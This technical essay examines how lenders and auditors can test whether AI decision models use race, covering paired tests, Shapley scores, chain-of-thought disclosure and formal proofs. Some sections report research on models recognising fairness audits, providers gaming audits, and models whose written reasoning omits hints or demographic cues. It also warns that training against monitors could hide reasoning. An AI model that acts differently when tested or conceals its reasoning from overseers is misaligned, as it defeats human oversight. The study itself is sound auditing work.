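These estimates depend on the causal assumptions and the statistical model Yu and colleagues fitted to the scores. A paired test needs neither, because the auditor observes both decisions. An employer could therefore use paired tests to check whether names affect its decisions, and a method like *PopResume* to study signs that normally vary together.

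### Whether race can be switched

In 2019 the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected that the test treats race as a trait that could be changed while everything else about a person stayed the same. Kohler-Hausmann argued that race can't be isolated in this way, because it consists partly of social position and the meanings a society attaches to it. On this view, detecting discrimination requires a theory of what race is and which kinds of treatment are unfair, and an experiment can't supply that theory.

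Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to causal models in 2020, using sex as their main example. A causal model might treat sex and its social consequences as separate variables. They argue that many of these supposed consequences are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If so, it makes no sense to vary sex while holding them all fixed.

The usual reply is that a paired test measures the effect of a signal. The auditor changes a name, not anyone's race, and can clearly ask whether the model's decision changes, whatever theory of race is correct. Morla and colleagues describe their test this way and say it does not provide the stronger kind of counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define.

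I expect most critics to accept this much, but it limits what a lender can claim. Names also signal social class and how familiar a person seems. When Morla and colleagues checked how people perceived the names they used, perceived class followed perceived race. A gap between two names could therefore be a response to class, though Kohler-Hausmann could answer that assumptions about class are part of what race means in America. The auditor still has to choose which signals to change together, and the signal reply doesn't help with that. A court faces the same choice when it asks whether the lender's decision would have been different without the protected attribute.

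### Recognizing the audit

Models can recognize both safety tests and fairness audits. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had sent earlier and asked what the requests were for. When a request asked the model to rank four identical applicants with different names, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. When the applicants also differed in quality, they did so only 2% of the time.

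The models ranked all the otherwise identical applicants as equal, including those who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. A tie was also the correct answer, so the ties don't show whether the models were hiding a preference. Auditors can avoid this ambiguity by disguising the comparison, or by submitting the two versions of an application separately so that the model can't compare them.

A provider that knows which queries come from the auditor can answer them with a fairer model than the one its customers get. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who tries to catch this by checking whether the answers are plausible, for example by comparing them with known outcomes. They prove that if the provider knows which answers the auditor would consider plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

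The auditor therefore has to keep the reference data private. In one experiment, where the task was to tell whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the unfairness that a provider could hide fell to about zero as the number of queries rose toward 5,000. In others, including predicting employment from census data, the provider could still hide some unfairness. When an outcome is hard to predict, even an honest provider's model makes many errors, and a dishonest provider can pass off its changes as ordinary errors. Loan defaults are hard to predict too, so private data would probably give a credit auditor only partial protection.

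Auditors can also submit applications through the same channel as ordinary customers. This makes their applications harder to identify, though a lender that verifies identities would soon notice fictitious applicants.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also be honest during the audit and change the model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study when an audit result would remain accurate after such a change. They assume the auditor knows what type of model the provider uses, and that the new model must give the same answers as the old one to every query in the audit, since the auditor could repeat those queries. An audit is manipulation-proof with error ε if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every model of that type that agrees with the recorded answers. In their main example, the audit estimates the gap between two groups' approval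 rates.

Whether this is feasible depends on the type of model. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score, a whole number from 300 to 850, is above some cutoff. The auditor can find the cutoff with ten queries by repeatedly halving the range. The lender then can't change any decision without contradicting one of its recorded answers. Ten randomly chosen scores would usually leave the lender some room to move the cutoff.

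For flexible models it doesn't help. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a provider's models can produce any pattern of answers, no strategy does better than random sampling. The approval gap could then lie anywhere in a range of width

2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 0 queried)

The range can be at most 2 wide, from −1 to 1. If the auditor has queried 10% of the possible applicants in each group, the range is still 1.8 wide, so the audit barely constrains a replacement model. In experiments on real data sets, linear models allowed little manipulation when the data set was large, while some flexible tree-based models allowed almost the maximum.

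The same reasoning applies to paired tests. After a model passes a test on 3,000 pairs, the provider could change it to give the same 6,000 answers but make all its other decisions depend on race, if the model is flexible enough. This is a worst case that requires deliberate cheating. An auditor can guard against it by drawing fresh random samples at unannounced times, or by requiring proof that the deployed model is the one that passed.

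Testing on fresh samples can reveal a change that affects many decisions, but some dependences are so rare or well concealed that no feasible number of queries would reveal them.

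## Evidence from importance scores

A paired test gives an auditor a list of decisions that changed. An importance score condenses that kind of information into one number per feature. A lender might offer a score near zero for race as evidence that its model does not use race. The meaning of that score depends on how the lender computed it.

### Three kinds of score

To compute permutation importance, an analyst takes people whose outcomes are known, shuffles one column so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how much the model's error rises. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call the ratio of the two errors model reliance:

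model reliance = error with the feature shuffled / error with the original data

A value of 1 means shuffling made no difference, and 2 means it doubled the error. Other researchers use the difference between the two errors, which is easier to use when the original error is zero.

Permutation importance measures how much this model's accuracy depends on the feature, so it can miss a feature that affects the model's decisions. As with erasure, shuffling race could reverse many decisions but leave accuracy unchanged, and race would then have a permutation importance of zero. Quantitative input influence counts changed decisions, so it would detect that such a model uses race.

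A second method is to retrain the model without the feature and compare the errors. This measures how useful the feature is for the task when the others are available. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the method compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either relies on the feature. If zip code can replace race, the second model will be as accurate as the first, even if the first used only race.

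The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a model, the members are the features, and the amount to divide is the difference between the output for one applicant and the average output. Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features in total, the set N, the Shapley value of feature i is

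φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

This is equivalent to revealing the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the expected output changes when feature i is revealed, and averaging that change over all possible orders. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is the most popular tool for estimating these values. More than 34,000 publications had cited their paper by May 2025, according to a passage quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026).

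People often justify the Shapley value by its axioms, which *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) restates for machine learning. For example, the scores must add up to the whole difference, and interchangeable features must get equal scores. The dummy axiom requires that a feature score zero if changing it never changes the output. A lender needs the converse, that a feature with a score of zero is unused, and the axiom does not guarantee this.

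### Two worked examples

Suppose the three-copies model predicts A itself in a population where half have A = 1. Altering one copy never changes the majority, so each copy's permutation importance is 0.

The Shapley value does better here. For a person with A = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the three scores must add up to 1/2. The copies are interchangeable, so each scores 1/6. The same score comes from revealing the copies one at a time and filling in the unknown ones from a random member of the population. The first copy revealed doesn't change the expected output, because the other two still determine the majority. The second raises it from 1/2 to 1, and the third adds nothing. Each copy comes second in a third of the orders, so its score is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. But an auditor who investigated only scores above 0.2 would still dismiss all three copies, unless they added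 up the scores of columns known to be related.

The second example comes from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A model receives a fair bit and an identical copy of it, outputs the bit, and ignores the copy. Consider a person whose bit is 1. The copy's Shapley value depends on how the analyst fills in the bit when only the copy is known:

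- The marginal version draws the missing bit from the whole population, whatever the copy's value is. The expected output stays at 1/2 when the copy is revealed, so the copy scores 0 and the bit scores 1/2.
- The conditional version draws it from people who have the same value of the copy. They all have a bit of 1, so revealing the copy first raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Revealing it second adds nothing. On average the copy scores 1/4, and so does the bit.

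| Score | Bit the model reads | Ignored copy | Each of the three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (rise in error rate) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in error rate after removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Retraining gives zero everywhere because a remaining copy can always take over.

### The dispute over missing features

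Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with conditional expectations, but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the scores should be defined with marginal expectations, because a program's inputs cause its output, and finding the effect of one input means setting its value while leaving the others alone. Typing a different value into the copy's field does not change the other field. The argument does not depend on how race affects income or address in the world, because it concerns only the values that someone enters into the program.

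Sundararajan and Najmi object to the conditional version because it can violate the dummy axiom. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave nonzero scores to the other seven too. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a feature it ignores. The method can also fail to distinguish between features when the data is detailed. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, each value alone identifies that patient, and all ten features get the same score.

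The marginal version avoids the first problem. Merrick and Taly (2019) prove in *The Explanation Game* that an ignored feature always scores zero if the analyst fills in missing features from reference inputs. In that case, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) are computed by running the model on inputs that differ only in feature i, so the two values are equal if the model ignores i.

Defenders of the conditional version reply that the marginal one runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as copies of a feature with the values 1, 0 and 0. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional values, argues that the model's output on such combinations has little practical relevance and that marginal values can mislead when features are highly dependent. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both versions, including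 that the conditional one requires a further model of how the features are related. It also notes that some researchers see crediting a feature the model ignores as an advantage, because this can reveal indirect influence.

I think the two versions bear on different claims of non-use. The marginal score for race concerns the race field itself, while the conditional score concerns how much a person's race tells us about the model's output, including through zip code and income. A lender could compute a conditional score for race even if its model had no race column, by adding race as an input that the model ignores. A high score would then be a reason to look for proxies, but ordinary differences in income could also produce it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third version, which counts a feature's indirect effects through other features but requires knowing how the features are causally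 connected.

Fisher and colleagues also suggest a conditional version of permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among people who match on all the others. This measures reliance on information that the other features don't contain. In the second example, everyone with the same copy has the same bit, so the shuffle changes nothing and the bit scores zero, even though it is the only input the model reads. Similarly, the closer zip code comes to determining race, the less reliance on race a conditional shuffle can detect.

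### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

If the data contain a bit and an exact copy of it, a model that uses only the copy is exactly as accurate as one that uses only the original bit. A lender therefore can't show that its model doesn't use race by pointing to another model that is equally accurate without using race.

Fisher and colleagues measure how much such models can differ. They choose a type of model and a reference model f₀, and collect every model of that type whose expected error is at most ε above that of f₀. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in this collection. If even the highest value is close to 1, no accurate model of this type relies much on the feature, and the lender can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest value is large, every accurate model of this type relies on the feature.

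They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They had scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, but not the tool itself, so they trained flexible models to reproduce the scores from age, number of prior offenses, whether the charge was a felony, race and sex. Among models whose error was at most about 10% higher than the reference model's, shuffling race and sex together raised the error by 0% to 56%. Shuffling the other three features raised it by 77% to 261%. Allowing for sampling error, the upper limit for race and sex was 73%.

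They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate imitations relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. Nobody can check that assumption without access to the tool. The range also begins at zero, so the data can't show whether COMPAS relies on race and sex modestly or not at all.

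### Features that matter but score zero

Létoffé and colleagues give an example with two independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose x₁ is race, x₂ is home ownership, and the output is a credit score.

| Race x₁ | Home ownership x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The average output is 3/4. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, revealing race first raises the expected output to 1, a change of +1/4. Revealing home ownership first raises it to 5/4, and revealing race then lowers it to 1, a change of −1/4. These changes cancel, so race scores 0, while home ownership scores 1/4. Yet this applicant's output would change if their race were different, and would not change if they didn't own a home. Marginal and conditional values are the same here because the features are independent.

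Other applicants' scores do reveal that the model relies on race. Race also scores 0 for applicants with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but it scores 1/2 or −1/2 for those without a home. If all features are independent, race can score zero for every possible applicant only if the model doesn't depend on it. This is because the output then splits into uncorrelated parts, one for each set of features, and the score of race is the sum of the parts that involve race, each divided by the number of features in it. Uncorrelated parts can add up to zero for everyone only if each of them is zero. Because this guarantee requires independent features, it doesn't cover populations where race has proxies, which is where auditors need it most.

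Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a logical test instead of a score. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values, once fixed, guarantee the prediction. In the three-copies model, fixing any two copies guarantees the output, so every copy is relevant. The paper shows that an irrelevant feature can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

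Létoffé and colleagues later described the same defect in some models with continuous inputs and outputs. They proposed a corrected score that keeps the Shapley formula but sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the example above, race scores 1 and home ownership scores 0.

They also compared the two kinds of score on real data, using a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.84 for a small data set about iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 for census data on income, and about 0 for images of handwritten digits. They describe this as essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the iris data. Still, an auditor who investigated only the top few features could clearly end up with different features depending on the score used. For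 complex models, their software uses only a sample of inputs to check whether a prediction is guaranteed. A corrected score of zero then shows that the sample contained no counterexample.

### Impossibility theorems

The simplest example of a misleading zero is a model that outputs its only input, which is spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a person whose input is 0, the output equals the average output, so the Shapley value is zero, yet any change to the input would change the output. Janzing and colleagues would not consider this a mistake, because they argue that an input equal to its average contributes nothing to the output's deviation from its average. That contribution is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show whether the output would change if the input did.

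In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result, which covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. They list SHAP among these methods, as well as integrated gradients, which is commonly used for neural networks.

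An auditor sees the scores for one person, and has to decide between two hypotheses about what happens when one feature changes slightly, for instance that the output stays the same or that it rises. For any score and either hypothesis, there is a model that fits both. This is possible because the score also depends on how the model treats people far from this one. In the worst case, therefore,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

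where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none. An auditor who tosses a coin does equally well.

The theorem has three conditions. The feature must be continuous, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. The comparison data must include values outside the small range of changes under test. The model must come from a class flexible enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it, as neural networks can. So the theorem applies to income or to an estimated probability of being Black, but not directly to a yes-or-no race field, for which we have to rely on the two-feature example.

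Worst cases could be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained neural networks on eight standard data sets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods based on small changes to the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a 2021 study of clinical trials that drew the conclusion the theorem rules out, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

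They recommend querying the model directly. If the auditor knows a limit on how fast the output can change, the probability of detecting a dependence of a given size approaches 1 as the auditor makes more queries at random points. For ten features together, about 20,000 queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output, if the features vary by 5% and the output never changes faster than the input. To check whether a yes-or-no race field affects the output for one applicant, a single extra query is enough if the model isn't random, which is much more direct than computing a Shapley value.

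### Averages and rare cases

Lenders often summarize a whole model by averaging each input's scores over many applicants. Suppose a model sends one application in a thousand to a special branch, which approves white applicants and rejects Black ones, and decides all other applications by repayment record alone. If race and repayment record each divide the population in half, and race, repayment record and the choice of branch are independent, the average size of the Shapley value is 0.0005 for race and 0.4995 for repayment record. Race would appear at the bottom of a chart of these averages, although it alone decides the outcome in the special branch.

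For people in the special branch, the Shapley value of race is about 0.25 in size, so an auditor who looked at the largest individual scores could find them, but only if the sample included some of them. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including none.

Averaging can also cancel effects in opposite directions. A partial dependence plot shows a model's average output when an analyst gives everyone the same value of one feature. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers whose chance of an interview rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. A single plot for age would average the two trends and could be nearly flat even if age strongly affected everyone's chances. Separate plots for each gender would show the difference. Hansen and Loftus add that such plots cover only a model's explicit inputs, so they may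 not reveal that a model without a gender column discriminates through a proxy.

### Using scores in an audit

A developer can also produce misleading scores on purpose. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) concludes that one can change theoretical SHAP scores at will, so that they bear no relation to a feature's real influence. A low score is therefore weak evidence of non-use if the company has something to hide and knows which score the auditor will use.

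Scores can still help an auditor decide which columns to test first. If a model has 400 columns, the auditor can't test every combination, but scores can rank the columns with little computation. A column that scores high and also predicts race well should be among the first to get a paired test. A nonzero marginal Shapley value also proves that the model reads the column, barring estimation error. The auditor should score groups of related columns together, check the largest individual scores as well as the average, and test some low-ranked columns at random.

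A score of zero proves non-use only under further conditions. If the model is known to be a weighted sum of its inputs, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. When race is a yes-or-no field and both values occur, no applicant has the average value, so a single score of exactly zero proves that race has zero weight. Exact scores of zero for every possible applicant also prove non-use if all features are independent. In both cases, the result shows only that the model doesn't use the race field, and the model could still use proxies for race.

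Corrected scores don't require the model to be a weighted sum or its features to be independent. However, their guarantee must be checked over all possible inputs, not just a sample, and a score of zero for one applicant shows non-use only for that applicant. To show non-use for everyone, the lender would have to prove that changing an applicant's race never changes the prediction, and that proof would make the score unnecessary.

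## Evidence from the model's stated reasons

Language models often write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or CoT, and it is easier to read than an importance score. A lender could save the CoT for every application and search it for references to race. If the search finds none, that could be evidence that the model does not use race, but its strength depends on how often written reasoning leaves out information that changed the answer.

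### The hint test

The standard test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models with public weights and 498 academic questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes this option is correct, and another says that the model chose it in an earlier conversation.
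3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of these have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is the number from step 4 divided by the number from step 3. The procedure is a paired test with an extra step. After the pair shows that the hint affected the answer, the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Some switches happen by chance. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the model evaluator METR asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 hard science questions twice, with no hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. So when a hint points to the right answer, some of the silent switches may have nothing to do with the hint. This is less of a problem with Young's hints, which always point to wrong answers.

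This line of research began in 2023 with Turpin and colleagues. According to *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar cases that differed in one feature, which affected the answers but never appeared in the reasoning.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a similar example with GPT-3.5, now an old model. They asked it whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. One explanation for choosing the 26-year-old woman emphasized her problem-solving skills, while one for choosing the 54-year-old woman emphasized her age and experience.

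Matton and colleagues score a model by the correlation between how much each fact affects its answers and how often its explanations cite it. A model can score high even when its explanations omit an influential fact that an auditor cares about. Suppose five facts have effects of 1, 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the explanations cite them 100%, 80%, 0%, 0% and 0% of the time. The correlation is 0.98, even though the third fact, which could be gender, affects the answers and never appears in the explanations.

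### Disclosure rates

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to models trained to reason before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and an answer that supposedly came from unauthorized access. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

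Young's own disclosure rates are higher, averaging 69.7% across 10,276 switches and ranging by model from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The number of parameters a model used had almost no relationship with its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the Anthropic figure. Young suggests this is because the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies counted disclosure differently.

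The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on how researchers count it. Young used two methods on the same transcripts. In one, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", as disclosure and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judges.

| Hint | Single judge | Keywords, then panel |
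|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A model can mention the professor but give only other reasons for the professor's answer. The keyword method counts this as disclosure, but the judge may not. An auditor of a hiring model would face the same problem with a sentence like "the candidate's gender is not relevant here", which mentions gender but denies that it matters.

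It also matters which text the auditor reads. In a rougher count based only on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some developers show outsiders only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning. If neither mentions race, that is even weaker evidence that the model didn't use it than if the full trace doesn't mention it.

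### Bias in hiring and lending

Hints in exam questions are artificial, and a model might be more or less likely to mention race than to mention a professor's opinion. In the hiring study described earlier, Karvonen and Marks also examined the models' written reasoning. In settings where interview rates differed significantly by race or gender, they searched the justifications from three commercial models for keywords and had GPT-4o review them. They found none that mentioned race or gender.

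They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which was trained to reason before answering. In one setting, it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white and male ones. Changing the demographic signal reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and none of the reasoning for these acknowledged race or gender. With zero disclosures in 63 independent cases, the formula for paired tests gives a 95% upper bound of 4.6% on the disclosure rate, far below the rates in most hint experiments.

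The prompts may be part of the explanation, since every one included a warning against bias. An instruction not to consider race could easily make a model less likely to cite race. But employers are likely to include such warnings in their own prompts, so the result is probably relevant to real hiring systems.

Asking for written reasoning also changed the decisions. With one company's description in the prompt, three models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they had to reason first, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An audit of a model that writes out its reasoning may therefore not apply to the same model when it answers without doing so.

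*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for unstated influences on a model's decisions. One language model reads a few applications and proposes attributes that might matter. Another writes two versions of each application that differ in a proposed attribute. The researchers then check whether changing the attribute reverses decisions significantly more often in one direction. They count an attribute as unstated if the reasoning cites it as a factor in at most 30% of the reversals.

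Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, they found unstated preferences of about 3 to 5 percentage points for women and for candidates with Black-sounding names. In lending, adding a sentence about a minority religion made Claude Sonnet 4 approve applicants 3.7 percentage points more often. For one applicant, the model's reasoning described the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version of the application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across all the cases where adding the sentence changed the decision, only 12.4% of responses cited religion.

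The 12.4% figure may understate how often the model mentions religion when religion affects its answer. The researchers ran each version once, so some of the reversals were probably random, and in those cases the model had no influence of religion to mention.

For most of the other combinations of model and attribute in the published results, the model's reasoning cited the attribute too often for it to count as unstated. But the researchers also counted statements that the attribute was "not a factor" as citations, so not every citation was an admission of use.

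### When written reasoning is informative

Some researchers think these results are weaker evidence against written reasoning than they seem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with a false one. A model's internal computation may not translate neatly into sentences, so an accurate account could still leave something out. This is a fair defense of written reasoning as an explanation, but it doesn't help a lender who needs to know whether the model used race, because an incomplete account could leave that out.

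*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why the omissions occur. Sentences in a chain of thought generally help the model reach an answer, and mentioning an influence often doesn't help. The influence can still nudge each step while leaving it plausible. The two descriptions of the same debt ratio fit this account well.

Information should therefore appear in the reasoning when the model has to write it down to use it. METR tested this with math problems that a model had failed to solve in ten attempts. Each problem came with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues contained the answer, while others required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002.

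METR classified a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model could almost never work it out when told to answer immediately. In 21,272 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B with such clues, researchers found only three where the reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make models hide what they were doing, but could not change this result for hard clues.

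The result depends on a loose definition of disclosure. A model that wrote out the calculation but claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream would meet it. When METR counted only acknowledgement of the clue as disclosure, models often failed to disclose even hard clues. METR also prompted the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

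METR also showed another model, o3, the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, and asked it to judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It caught about 99% even when the clue simply contained the answer. A correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if no valid derivation leads to it. Résumé screening doesn't have this advantage, because "limited leadership experience" is a believable reason to reject almost anyone.

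METR itself says that some simple behaviors may be undetectable in a model's reasoning, and gives the example of taking protected classes into account when reviewing résumés. A model doesn't need several written steps to associate a name with a gender. Removing the names does not necessarily make the inference hard enough to require written steps, since Karvonen and Marks found that bias based on the candidate's college was also invisible in the reasoning.

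Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, extended the comparison to 11 newer models, testing each on 60 questions chosen because the model could usually answer them without help. With simple hints, every model silently chose the hinted wrong answer more often than it chose that answer without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With a hint that required arithmetic, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation.

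Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models were unable to decode the harder hints or just less inclined to follow them. They also found that some models need written reasoning more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, while most of the others could not. A lender that replaces its model with a more capable one therefore can't assume that the new model will write down the same steps.

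Models also disclose hints when they don't need to, though. In a further experiment with five types of coded hint, when a model followed a hint, it mentioned the hint at least 70% of the time, even when it could have decoded it silently.

### How much silence and disclosure are worth

Suppose that when a model uses some information, its reasoning mentions this with probability d, and that it never mentions the information otherwise. Silence then multiplies the odds of use by 1 − d. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model used the information in a given decision, silence changes this as follows:

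| Evidence for d | d | Chance of use after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 63 reversed hiring decisions, Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic's hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 43% |
| Young's hints, average of 12 models | 69.7% | 23% |
| METR's clues, with o3 as the reader | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Silence is strong evidence in METR's setting, but may be worth nothing in hiring.

Reading more transcripts doesn't necessarily give stronger evidence of non-use, because whether a model mentions an influence depends heavily on what the influence is. In work that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints in logic puzzles 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If each use of a piece of information had an independent 25% chance of being disclosed, the chance that 20 uses would all go unmentioned would be only 0.3%. But the uses are not independent, and if a model never mentions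 race even when it uses it, additional transcripts that don't mention race add no evidence of non-use.

A lender also can't use a value of d measured in an experiment with hints. To measure d for race, someone has to find decisions that race changed and read the model's reasoning for them. Finding even one such decision already disproves a claim that race never matters.

A model's statement that it did rely on an attribute is much better evidence. Suppose its reasoning mentions the attribute as a factor in 25% of the cases where it used it and 1% of the cases where it didn't. A mention then raises the probability of use from 50% to 96%. The 1% is only an illustration. Statements of reliance can also be wrong. Matton and colleagues found that explanations of answers to medical questions made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answer. An auditor who reads that a model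 rejected an applicant partly because of age should therefore change the age and run the application again.

Searching the reasoning takes little effort and can turn up influences that nobody thought to test. It becomes less useful if the lender trains or instructs the model not to mention protected attributes. Dhoot and Hao warn that if developers trained models against monitors, the models might stop writing down what they could compute silently. The lender's transcripts would then contain no references to race, even if race still affected the model's decisions.

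## Evidence from proofs, withheld inputs and training records

Race could still affect a decision that nobody examined, no matter how many applications an auditor tests. A mathematical proof can rule this out for every possible application, and so can a record that establishes that the model never received the applicant's race. But the proof has to be about the model the lender runs, and neither the proof nor the record shows what went into the model's training.

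### Withholding an input

A model that receives only x computes f(x), which is the same whatever the applicant's race. Withholding the race field therefore guarantees noninterference for that field on every application, without testing, but not for other fields such as zip code, name or school.

The guarantee also depends on how the lender computes the other inputs. In Chockler and Halpern's example, the bank has no gender column but hides gender in the last digit of the salary. An auditor who relies on withholding therefore needs the full list of inputs and the code that produces each one.

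Sometimes a lender has a reason to keep the attribute. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes a credit model that should ignore age except above some threshold, where applicants who ask for more money are less likely to get it. The lender has to give this model the applicant's age and then show that age makes no difference where it shouldn't.

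### Proving that an input cannot change a decision

Most of this research concerns networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise, so for any one application the neuron is either on or off. Once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and we can easily check whether age can push that sum across the cutoff. But n neurons have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons.

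Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, give the problem to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. The constraints require two copies of the network to give different decisions on applications that differ only in the protected attribute. The decisions depend on the attribute if the solver finds such a pair of applications, and don't if it proves that none exists. The solver may also run out of time before it does either. To make the search faster, they divide the possible applications into regions and, for each region, delete the neurons that stay off throughout it.

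*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates with ranges instead. Its example is a tiny hiring network that takes an applicant's interview score (1 to 5), gender, and years of experience (0 to 5). This gives 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs that differ only in gender. The network accepts an applicant if its output is above 0.

1. Compute the range of outputs for all women and for all men. Both ranges include values above and below 0, so this settles nothing.
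2. Split the applicants by interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the output lies between 1.49 and 2.65 for women and between 1.0 and 2.36 for men. The network accepts all of them, so gender makes no difference in these 12 pairs, which are 40% of the total.
3. Split the rest again. A score of exactly 3 turns out to be safe as well, which certifies another 20%.
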